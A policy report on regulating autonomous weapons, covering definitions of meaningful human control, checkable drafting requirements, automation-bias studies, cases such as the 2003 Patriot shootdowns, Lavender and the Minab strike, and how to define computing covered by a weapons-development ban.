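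The expert group's definition works least well for a drone that loses contact with its operator. Excluding the drone from the definition is reasonable if the operator chose a single tank. But if the operator chose a group of vehicles that later scattered or mixed with civilian traffic, the drone has to work out which vehicles still belong to the group, and the definition may still exclude the drone.

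American policy has a similar weakness, because its classification of homing weapons depends partly on the crew's tactics. An inspector cannot tell from examining a weapon what tactics its crew will use in the future.

The ICRC's definition is the clearest on the sentry gun but less helpful for simple weapons that react to whatever touches them. The ICRC counts some landmines as autonomous weapons, whereas Sari argues that mines do not select targets because they do not compare alternatives. A separate CCW protocol already regulates mines, so a new treaty could exclude them.

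None of the definitions covers software that only proposes targets. If an army connected the same software directly to a missile launcher and removed the officer who approves its proposals, the combination would meet the expert group's definition.

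## Writing human control as checkable requirements

Most supporters of a treaty would let armies keep some autonomous weapons as long as people control them. Anyone who drafts or enforces such a rule has to know what counts as control, which the phrase "meaningful human control" does not specify.

### Where the phrase came from

The British organization Article 36 proposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013. A month earlier, a British defense minister had promised Parliament that the operation of weapons "will always be under human control". But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step". The ministry thought this would be legal if the software properly assessed the requirements of humanitarian law.

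Article 36 replied that somebody sets at least some parameters for every weapon's mission, so setting parameters cannot be enough. It wanted people to control each individual attack, which required three things:

- Operators and planners have enough information about the target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's effects and the reason for suggesting each object as a target.
- An operator starts the attack by a positive action.
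- The people who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for the outcome.

An attack could include several objects, but Article 36 thought human control would stop being meaningful if a weapon made multiple attacks that each needed a new assessment of the target and its surroundings. This is the most demanding part of the proposal because it would rule out a drone that destroys one tank after another over an afternoon, however carefully an officer planned the launch.

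In a briefing for members of Parliament, Article 36 (2015) explained that "meaningful" control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them. Article 36 (2016) added that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and that people should be able to intervene in time. It acknowledged that this list does not show how much control is enough.

### Reasons, responsibility and limits

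In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) took their idea of control from the philosophical debate on free will, where people have "guidance control" over an action if it results from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this into two conditions that engineers could design for.

Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose a commander wants to destroy enemy tanks but spare crews who surrender. A drone that dives on a tank flying a white flag fails this condition, even if an operator is watching. A ship's gun that shoots down an incoming missile while the sailors do nothing might satisfy it, because the captain wants the missile shot down.

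The "tracing" condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and recognizes their own responsibility for its behavior. A minister who accepts responsibility in advance, as Champagne and Tonkens proposed, would meet this condition only if they also understood the weapon.

Tracking explains well why a person with a button may still lack control, but inspectors cannot observe whether a machine responds to reasons. Instead, the army could list situations in which its commanders would want the weapon to hold fire, such as when someone raises a white flag or a bus is beside the tank. The inspectors would then stage those situations and check whether the weapon holds fire.

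*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, offered a more practical scheme. SIPRI notes that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target, so the report proposed three kinds of limit: on the weapon, such as the types of target it may attack; on the environment in which an army uses it; and on the user's role, which must include supervision.

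The ICRC describes these measures as ways to "reduce or compensate for" unpredictability. The wording suggests that one limit could make up for another. A commander who expects jamming to interrupt supervision might choose a smaller area, or a stretch of sea without civilian ships. Article 36's 2013 proposal allows less of this substitution, because it requires information, action and accountability in every attack. A drafter can combine the two approaches by setting a minimum for each requirement and letting commanders loosen one limit if they tighten another, provided every minimum is still met.

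### The Geneva and American wordings

The expert group's drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", while American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Both phrases let the amount of human involvement vary with the circumstances, but the American wording does not mention control.

The United States has explained that human judgment can consist of decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it. The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020) notes that the same tank-hunting missile can be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how an operator uses it. In another paper for the expert group, the United States identified people's reliance on weapons to select and engage targets as the most important issue. If so, the best evidence is test results showing that the weapon does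 what its users expect. Control also requires that somebody can limit or stop the weapon.

American officials could approve a drone that hunts tanks in radio silence for three hours over 50 square kilometers if tests showed that it stayed within the time and area its commander intended. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS would add limits on the number of attacks and on changes to the mission, but it gave no figures, so a government could set very loose limits and still claim to follow it.

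In other respects the American policy is stricter. The directive (annotated text in Scharre 2023) also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. American policy therefore requires appropriate human judgment for a drone that loses contact with its operator and continues towards a formation the operator chose, whereas the Geneva definition excludes such a drone. The directive also covers design and development, both of which states removed from the Geneva text.

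The word "control" may add little to the Geneva wording in practice. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, asked delegations in 2025 whether people could exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target. Türkiye's delegate said yes in September 2026, telling the United Nations meeting that the text does not require constant direct control and that a weapon may act autonomously within mission parameters a person has authorized. On that reading, a carefully planned launch could satisfy both standards.

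The requirement also became weaker in later drafts. Digital Watch reports that the November 2024 version prohibited using weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgment. By December 2025, the draft described such control as "needed" and recommended measures to ensure it, so using a weapon without it no longer violated a specific prohibition.

During the final session, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to put "human" before both "judgment" and "control". A few days later, In den Bosch presented the adopted report and spoke of "control and human judgment", according to the United Nations transcript. Because "human" comes after "control" in that phrase, a government could argue that software may exercise the control as long as a person exercises the judgment, which would bring the Geneva standard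 very close to the American one. A drafter should write "human control and human judgment", even though it is repetitive.

### Ten requirements

The table turns the principle into rules for one weapon, a drone that searches for tanks while an operator supervises it. The numbers are only illustrations, and a drafter would need test results to choose real ones.

| Requirement | Example of a rule | Evidence of compliance |
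|---|---|---|
| Allowed targets | Tanks only; nobody can change the target profile in flight | Tests of the installed software on tanks, buses, tractors and people |
| Area | Half a square kilometer, which the commander marks before launch | The mission file, the flight log, and tests at the boundary under jamming |
| Duration | Ten minutes, after which the drone disarms | Time stamps and tests of the timer |
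| Number of attacks | One for each authorization | A count of munitions used, compared with authorizations |
| Information | The operator sees the boundary, nearby civilian traffic and the reason for each match | Screen recordings, and trials in which operators explain the match |
| Time to decide | At least 30 seconds between the match and the dive | Time stamps for the match, the operator's response and the dive |
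| Means to stop | A recall command, and automatic disarming if contact fails | Tests that measure how long the drone takes to disarm |
| Training | Operators pass a test on the current software version | Scores, dates and version numbers |
| Records | The army keeps sensor data, commands and software versions | Inspectors reconstruct a sample of missions |
| Responsible person | A named commander authorizes each mission | A signed order, and an interview about the weapon's limits |

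Inspectors can check the target profile, the timer and the recall command before a war, using one drone and a test range. They need records of real missions to judge the actual areas, decision times and authorizations. A treaty that provides only for hardware inspections would therefore leave much of human control unchecked.

The rule on targets should allow only objects that are military by nature. In August 2026, the ICRC asked states to restore this restriction. The December 2025 draft uses the looser phrase "military objects", which could include a civilian bus while it carries soldiers.

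In *Target profiles*, Article 36 treats area and duration as a single "envelope" of time and space in which the weapon works without human engagement. Increasing either gives the weapon more chances to encounter something its user did not foresee. A limit on the number of attacks ensures that a person reconsiders the situation after each strike.

The rule against changing the mission should also avoid vague qualifiers. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that observers at a January 2026 consultation objected that the draft forbade the weapon only from "significantly" modifying its mission parameters on its own. In den Bosch told the United Nations meeting in September that he preferred "material" because words like "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. "Material" is hardly clearer, so a drafter could instead list the target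 profile, boundary, time limit and number of attacks, and forbid the weapon from loosening any of them. Inspectors could check the software with a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

The information operators get depends on decisions officials make years earlier. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a SIPRI briefing on procurement, the stage at which buyers specify how people and machines will interact. If the purchase contract doesn't require the software to give a reason for each match, the operator may see only a red box around a truck. The final Geneva report offers little help with this, because states removed references that included one to explainability, as Human Rights Watch notes.

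The thirty-second time limit is useful only if the operator has just one decision to make in that time, so the rule should also limit how many drones each operator supervises. Even then, the time stamps would show only that the operator had time to think. Only tests with real operators can establish whether they use that time to think.

Records are the weakest form of evidence because the army that might have broken the rules usually keeps them. One remedy is to have each drone calculate a hash, a short code derived from its log, when it lands or loses contact, and to have the army deposit the hash with a neutral body. The army could keep the log secret, but if it later changed the log, the hashes would no longer match. It could still fail to deposit a hash, so inspectors would have to compare the number of deposits with the number of drones the army has used.

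The named commander should satisfy the tracing condition, which requires one person to be both informed and in charge. The condition is not met if an engineer understands the software but the commander who signs the order does not. To check this, an interviewer could ask the commander which vehicles the drone tends to confuse with tanks and compare the answer with the test results.

### What a smaller search area achieves

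Suppose the drone searches an area with 10 civilian trucks per square kilometer, and its software has a 2% chance of mistaking each truck for a tank. The expected number of false matches is the density of trucks multiplied by the area and the error rate:

- In 4 square kilometers there are 40 trucks, so the expected number is 40 × 0.02 = 0.8. The chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%.
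- In 0.5 square kilometers there are 5 trucks, so the expected number is 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%.

The calculation assumes that no person checks the matches. If an operator caught nine out of ten false matches, the expected number in the larger area would fall to 0.08 and the chance of at least one to about 8%. An army would have to show that its operators catch that many.

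It also assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one mistake does not make another more likely. Real software may fail on many trucks at once. For example, it might make no mistakes in normal light but mistake every truck for a tank when the sun is low, as it is on 2% of missions. The average error rate would still be 2%, and the expected number of false matches in the larger area would still be 0.8. But two missions in 100 would have 40 false matches each, and the rest would have none. Limiting the number of attacks contains this kind of failure better than limiting the area does.

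Traffic also moves, so the figure of 40 trucks applies only to a single moment. If new trucks replace them every 20 minutes, a drone that circles for an hour encounters 120. The expected number of false matches rises to 2.4 and the chance of at least one to about 91%, although the area has not changed.

The drone may find a real tank before it mistakes a truck for one. Suppose it carries one charge, the area contains one tank that the software always recognizes, and the drone encounters the vehicles in random order. It would then hit the tank about 69% of the time in the larger area and about 95% of the time in the smaller one, and would otherwise hit a civilian truck. To get the better odds of the smaller area, the commander must already know which half square kilometer the tank is in.

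An army could also get around an area limit by splitting the search among several drones. Eight drones that each search half a square kilometer cover the same 4 square kilometers and produce the same 0.8 expected false matches. Smaller areas reduce the total risk only if a commander looks at new information before each launch and leaves out the places with heavy civilian traffic. The rule should therefore limit the area of the whole operation or require a new assessment for each drone.

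### Is the phrase too vague to enforce?

People sometimes use "meaningful human control" to mean control over different things. Article 36 wrote about control over individual attacks, but *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that others dropped this qualification. Without it, the phrase could refer to control over the weapon system, over its selection and attack functions, or over each attack. A navy that can switch a weapon off controls it in the broadest sense, even if nobody considered a particular strike.

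Newer wordings have the same defect. When Britain adopted "context-appropriate human involvement" in 2022, British campaigners welcomed the policy's recognition that some weapons are unacceptable but complained that it lacked detail, according to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) defend the phrase "meaningful human control" as a "constructive ambiguity" that helped states talk before they agreed on the difference between autonomy and automation. They also accept that the phrase is a placeholder and must be replaced with precise content. *Filling the Empty Box*, published by the European Society of International Law, tries to give the phrase legal content and outlines what a new CCW protocol might contain.

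The phrase "meaningful human control" is vague, but that objection is much less persuasive against a rule that requires a drone to disarm after ten minutes. However, people can obey precise rules without exercising control. If a rule requires operators to wait at least 30 seconds before confirming a match, an operator can comply by confirming every match after 31 seconds without looking at the screen.

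A treaty should contain both the specific requirements and the general standard of meaningful human control. Breaking a numerical limit would itself be a violation, and a court could still find that control was lacking even if an army met every limit. Humanitarian law already works partly this way. Nobody can state exactly when civilian harm becomes excessive, as the advocacy group Article 36 noted in 2013, but commanders still have to make that judgment and courts can review it.

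### Do fixed limits defeat the military purpose?

An army may want autonomous weapons because it does not know where the enemy's tanks are. A drone confined to half a square kilometer for ten minutes is little help in finding them, and an enemy who learns the time limit can hide until it expires. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer (2021) admits that the military value of autonomy is hard to give up, but argues that the strategic and ethical risks of leaving it unregulated outweigh that value.

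A drafter can answer much of this objection by fixing the acceptable risk and letting the search area vary. The largest permitted area is the allowed number of expected false matches divided by the product of the error rate and the density of civilian trucks. Suppose the allowed number is 0.1 and the error rate is 2%. Where there are 10 civilian trucks per square kilometer, the drone may search half a square kilometer. In a desert with one truck for every 10 square kilometers, it may search 50 square kilometers. In a town with 200 trucks per square kilometer, it may search only 0.025 square kilometers, or about three and a half soccer fields.

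This rule would also reward better engineering, since halving the error rate doubles the permitted area. The treaty could state the formula publicly while commanders keep each mission's area and duration secret until inspectors review the records. A defense against incoming missiles would need different limits, because its operators don't have 30 seconds to approve each shot. They could restrict its targets to missiles and warn civilian aircraft to stay away.

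The choice of 0.1 is political, and staying below that limit would not make an attack lawful. A commander would still have to cancel a strike if the expected civilian harm were excessive. The formula also depends on an honest traffic count, so the mission file should record who made the estimate, when and from what source.

Some military disadvantages would remain. An army that cannot observe civilian traffic behind enemy lines cannot reliably estimate its density for the formula, so it would need a person to choose each target there.

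## Testing whether human control works

Operators who approve whatever the software proposes may satisfy the requirements for human control on paper, but the weapon would strike the same targets without them. To find out whether operators control a weapon, testers have to measure how often the operators stop it when the software is wrong.

### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft and could not see all of its features clearly. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right, whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human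 analyst, and whether the adviser had completed extensive testing.

Participants changed their answer after 23% of the recommendations. When the advice came from an AI, the people who knew the least about AI changed their answer about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to trust it too much.

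These percentages combine right and wrong advice, so they do not show how often people made a mistake by following the AI. The task was also very hard for most participants. In practice rounds, they correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, when guessing would have given 2.5. Participants who were guessing had good reason to accept advice that seemed better informed.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), and the comparison group did so in 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). The paper also gives raw rates of 3.9%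 and 9.0%, which are lower because they include rounds with correct advice in the total.

This is encouraging for armies, but the reason for the difference is unclear. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain it, but cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at recognizing aircraft, getting 77% correct in practice, compared with 52% for the comparison group. The estimates adjust for practice scores, but the cadets were volunteers and took the survey in 2025, three years after the comparison group.

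The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which is probably an overestimate. Only about half of the rounds contained correct advice, so participants would have had to reject roughly nine out of ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes people who had already given the right answer and kept it. The 8.3% figure may be too low, because a cadet who had already made the AI's mistake could not switch to it.

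### How closely the experiments resemble combat

Air-defense crews do have to identify aircraft quickly from incomplete information. But the participants were not tired or in danger, and the cadets took a median of only 12 minutes to finish the survey.

The advice in these experiments was wrong half the time, and no army would knowingly field software that inaccurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when the software is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Operators who rarely see an error may stop looking for one. Participants also had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas an operator in combat often sees the machine's label first and may never form an independent opinion.

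Both differences suggest that automation bias could be worse in combat than in the experiments. But professional crews have more training than cadets, and knowing that lives depend on their answers may make them more careful. The experiments also could not measure what happens when software misses a threat and the operator fails to notice, because participants always answered before receiving advice.

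### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot, a missile-defense system, shot down two friendly aircraft.

On March 22, 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading for the battery. The battery sent a signal to check whether the aircraft was friendly but received no response. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and the missile killed both airmen aboard the Tornado.

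The British inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found several contributing causes:

- The Tornado's identification system had a fault that its crew did not know about.
- The Patriot computer used very broad criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles, and the descending Tornado met them.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
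- The crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognizing false alarms.

If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation nevertheless found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. These findings are compatible, since a crew can correctly follow bad procedures.

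On April 2, Patriot missiles hit an American F/A-18 returning to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as The Register (2004) reported. The system had misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traced both shootdowns to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before. Army tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not include this information. An Army board of inquiry called the system "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

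The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the first 30 days of the war, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. Patriot fired on only about one friendly sortie in 20,000, but two of the 11 engagements by American crews (18%) were against friendly aircraft. Even a very rare error can account for a large share of attacks when friendly sorties outnumber enemy missiles by thousands to one.

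Patriot succeeded or probably succeeded against all nine missiles, so crews had good reason to trust it. Most could have served through the whole war without facing a false alarm. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, but the Tornado's case shows why that is not enough by itself. The Patriot crew already had the final decision but lacked practice in recognizing when the system was wrong. According to Hawley, the board also wanted training scenarios to contain "unbriefed surprises".

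### The Lavender reports

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used software called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected fighters. His sources were unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to Fortune (2024), which could not verify their accounts, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people.

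Longreads (2024) quotes the original report, in which a source called the staff who approved targets a "rubber stamp". The source normally spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorizing a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. The officers reportedly knew that the Lavender software was wrong in about 10% of cases. Ynetnews reports that the army had estimated the software's accuracy by checking a random sample.

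The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes this account. It told The Guardian that the system is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It also said analysts must independently examine each target. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, also think the claim that reviews lasted seconds was probably wrong.

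If the reported figures were correct and applied to the whole list, the total review time would be:

37,000 people × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours.

One officer working eight hours a day could finish this in 26 days. With a 10% error rate, Lavender would have wrongly marked 3,700 people. That figure is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, because the army may not have approved or carried out a strike on everyone it marked.

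The reports do not include how many of the 3,700 errors the officers caught, and their control cannot be judged without that number. Checking that a target was male could catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but would miss most other errors. An officer quoted by Common Dreams attributed many mistakes to suspects passing their phones to other people, and many of those people would also have been men.

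A more careful review would have been feasible. Ten minutes for each of the 37,000 people would take about 6,170 hours, which 50 officers could complete in just over two weeks. But the review would help only if the officers looked at evidence other than the data Lavender had already used.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, a missile strike destroyed an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The strike reportedly killed between 157 and 168 people, most of them children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a neighboring military compound.

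The American military was using the Maven Smart System to help choose targets. Based on a Bloomberg report about the Pentagon's inquiry, The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* says an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019. But the analyst recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military.

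Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, citing the Washington Post, reports that American staff relied heavily on Maven and apparently expected it to detect outdated intelligence. Palantir, Maven's maker, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that former military officials blamed people rather than AI.

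On October 23, when the Pentagon had not yet published its inquiry, retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision in the Minab strike (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). If he is right, human approval did not prevent the strike. The available accounts are second-hand and do not establish how carefully anyone reviewed the target.

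The House bill's rule that commanders check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source may have a weakness. At Minab, the outdated record was a non-AI source, so checking the target against it would have confirmed the mistake. To catch the mistake, a reviewer needed recent satellite images, which showed a playground and a wall separating the school from the compound.

The military has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). The AI checks may catch similar errors if they compare the database with newer information, but not if they rely on the same records.

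### Testing operators with false targets

Testers can measure an operator's control by inserting errors they already know about. For a drone that searches for tanks under supervision, the test could work as follows:

1. Testers collect recordings in which the software labels a bus, a tractor or another protected object as a tank. They mix these false targets with real ones.
2. Operators review the recordings at their usual controls, without knowing which targets are false or how many there are.
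3. The testers vary the time available, the number of drones each operator supervises and the length of the shift.
4. The control station logs every approval and rejection, the response time, and any extra information the operator opened.
5. Someone outside the unit chooses the false targets and calculates the results.

The test needs real targets because an operator who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. It should also include several kinds of error. In some recordings, the software could mistake a truck for a tank. In others, it could recognize a tank correctly, but a bus stops beside it or the crew raises a white flag. For headquarters staff who review proposed targets, some of the false targets should come from outdated records, as at Minab.

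Testers should take the time limits from real missions. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, while Lavender's users reportedly took 20 seconds. If operators catch nearly all false targets in 60 seconds but miss many in 30, the rule should require at least 60 seconds or reduce the number of drones each operator controls.

Giving operators a reason for each match may not prevent misplaced trust. Kahn and colleagues note that overly simple or mentally demanding explanations can increase it. Testers could compare screens with and without explanations, and could also hide the software's label until the operator has made an initial judgment.

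### How many false targets a test needs

The miss rate is the probability that an operator approves a false target. If the miss rate is p, the chance of rejecting n false targets in a row is (1 − p)^n.

If the miss rate were 5% or higher, the chance of 59 correct rejections in a row would be at most 0.95^59, or just under 5%. Such a run therefore supports a miss rate below 5% at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 1% takes 299 correct rejections in a row, because 0.99^299 is also just under 5%.

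| Miss rate to support at 95% confidence | False targets needed with no misses | False targets needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |

Before the test starts, testers must fix the number of false targets and the number of misses allowed. If they instead kept testing until an operator correctly rejected 59 false targets in a row, even a careless operator would eventually pass.

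A test with 59 false targets and no allowed misses would fail nearly all careless operators, but it would also fail many who meet the 5% standard. Someone who approved 8.3% of false targets, the estimated rate for the West Point cadets, would have about a 0.6% chance of passing. An operator with a 2% miss rate would pass only about 30% of the time. A longer test that allows a few misses would separate careless operators from competent ones more fairly.

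Like the calculation for search areas, this one assumes that mistakes are independent, so the 59 false targets should not all come from similar scenes. The result also depends on whom the army tests. If 59 operators each reject one false target, that is evidence that the average miss rate is low, but a few operators may still approve everything.

Realistic tests take a long time because false targets should be rare. If one match in 50 is false, an operator must review 2,950 matches to encounter 59 false ones. At 30 seconds each, this takes almost 25 hours. Reviewing enough matches to encounter 299 false ones would take about 125 hours. Testers could make false targets more common to save time, but operators would notice and become unusually alert.

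Some airport X-ray machines occasionally insert the image of a gun or bomb into the scan of a harmless bag, so supervisors can test screeners during ordinary work over many months. An army could test weapon operators in a similar way by inserting false targets during exercises. Doing this in combat would be risky because a false target could distract operators from a real threat. The control station would also need a reliable way to stop the weapon from firing if an operator approved the false target.

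### Why override rates can mislead

An army might present its override rate, the share of the software's recommendations that operators reject, as evidence of human control. A low rate can mean that the software is accurate or that the operators are not checking its recommendations.

Units with the same override rate can differ in how many wrong targets they approve. Suppose two units each receive 1,000 software recommendations and reject no correct ones. In the first unit, the software is right 99% of the time, and attentive operators reject all 10 wrong recommendations. In the second, the software is right 90% of the time, and inattentive operators reject only 10 of the 100 wrong recommendations. Both units have an override rate of 1%, but the first approves no wrong targets and the second approves 90.

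Inserting errors would let testers tell attentive operators from inattentive ones. If testers gave each unit 60 false targets of similar difficulty, the attentive operators would reject nearly all of them and the inattentive ones would reject about six.

A high override rate does not prove that human control is good, since operators may be rejecting correct recommendations. Those errors could leave soldiers undefended against an incoming missile, or lead commanders to remove the operator from the decision.

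Mission logs can help inspectors decide where to look by showing, for example, which operators approve every match just after the minimum waiting time. Inspectors could also compare override rates between operators, or between the beginning and end of a shift. They could then ask an independent team to re-examine a random sample of approved targets using newer information. The Israeli army reportedly used random sampling to measure the accuracy of Lavender, its AI targeting system, and the same method could measure how many of the system's errors officers approved.

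### Comparing operators with unaided people

Defenders of AI-assisted targeting can reply that people also make mistakes without it. Before the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, its crew overruled a computer system that had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues. People may also defer too much to other people. The West Point cadets changed their answers about as often when the advice came from a human analyst as when it came from an AI.

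This is a good objection to demanding that operators never miss an error, but it does not show that adding software improves their decisions. Showing that requires a direct comparison. Testers could randomly assign trained operators to review the same recordings with or without the software, and also run the software by itself. Both groups would need the same sensor data and realistic deadlines. If people working alone normally take ten minutes per target, giving them only 20 seconds in the test would make the software look better than it is.

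If the software makes no more mistakes without an operator than with one, the operator is not improving its accuracy, though an army may still want a person to be accountable. A fair assessment of the software also requires comparing it with human analysts who examine the same images. Military Times reports that Maven correctly identifies objects roughly 60% of the time, but that figure is not enough to judge it without the analysts' score.

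Testers should also count total errors, because software lets armies attack far more targets. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit using Maven needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Suppose a headquarters approves 100 targets a week without software, and 5% are wrong. With software it approves 1,000, and 2% are wrong. The error rate has fallen by more than half, but wrongful approvals have risen from 5 to 20 a week.

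## Defining the computing and the weapons work covered

A ban on using AI computing for weapons development would apply while engineers are still designing a weapon, long before anyone can test its operators. Drafters of the ban have little existing law to copy.

No enacted law or treaty appears to ban the use of computing infrastructure for weapons development as such. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on only two searches that did not cover treaty texts, export-control rules, or laws outside the United States and the European Union. Export controls are the most likely place to find an exception, since some already depend on how a foreign buyer intends to use an item.

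Some treaties ban the development of a whole class of weapons. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) gives the example of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, and the Chemical Weapons Convention works the same way. A government that designed a nerve agent for use in war would violate the chemical treaty whether or not its chemists used computers. A separate rule on computing would not make that work any more illegal, but it could impose duties on the owners of the computers, who may never see the weapon.

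Most recent American proposals on data centers mainly address electricity, water and household bills rather than weapons. Tech Policy Press' *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* counted 473 data center bills in state legislatures in 2026. Legislators in fifteen states introduced bills for moratoriums on approving new data centers in the 2025–26 session, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures cited by the North Dakota Legislature. In June 2026, 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on building data centers, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026). Such a ban applies to a hospital's data center as well as a missile maker's, and both can still rent computers in another city.

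### Four ways to define the computing

A drafter can define covered computing by the facility, the amount of computing, the customer or the purpose.

A facility test depends on the building and its equipment. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in 2026, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and the environment. It defines an AI data center as the buildings and stationary equipment on one site, or on connected sites, under common ownership or operation. The facility must also meet one of two conditions:

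- people use it to develop or operate AI models "at scale"; or
- it can draw more than 20 megawatts, and it either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or has liquid cooling for its hardware.

Maine's legislature chose a threshold of 20 megawatts for a data center moratorium that the governor later vetoed, according to Insurance Journal's *Maine Legislature Approves First State Moratorium on Big Data Centers* (2026). New York's legislature chose the same threshold, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*. The threshold is easy to check because an inspector can find the power supply and cooling in the building plans before anyone installs a chip.

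But the threshold is far above what many weapons need. If each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a 20-megawatt facility can run about 13,000 chips. The program that recognizes tanks would need one chip for 28 hours or, in theory, the whole facility for about eight seconds.

The bill's other condition could cover smaller facilities, but neither the bill nor its summary, *Section by Section*, defines "at scale". The bill also does not define "connected". A company that linked two 15-megawatt sites in different towns by fiber-optic cable could argue that they were separate facilities, each below the threshold.

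In November 2025, the Council of the European Union's draft *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025) dealt with this problem more directly. It defined an "AI gigafactory" as a facility able to handle the complete life cycle of very large AI models. A gigafactory could have several sites, even in different countries, as long as one of them was gigafactory-sized by itself. The EU wants to support these facilities, so it has a reason to insist on one large site. A ban would need to count linked sites together, even if all of them are small.

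The Sanders definition also comes from a bill with no clause on weapons or military work. The bill's moratorium applies to building and upgrading data centers, so engineers could still use existing ones to design missiles.

A test based on the amount of computing, such as the EU AI Act's FLOP threshold for general-purpose models, avoids arguments about which buildings are covered. An EU regulation on public supercomputers instead defines supercomputing by problems that "cannot be handled by standard computing systems". This relative wording stays current as technology improves, but customers may not be able to tell whether it covers their work. A fixed number is clearer but becomes outdated sooner.

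Neither version covers the tank recognizer. A rule that counts only the FLOP used to train AI would exclude much conventional simulation too, such as modeling the airflow over a missile's fins, no matter how large the computer. A customer can also split a big task among several accounts.

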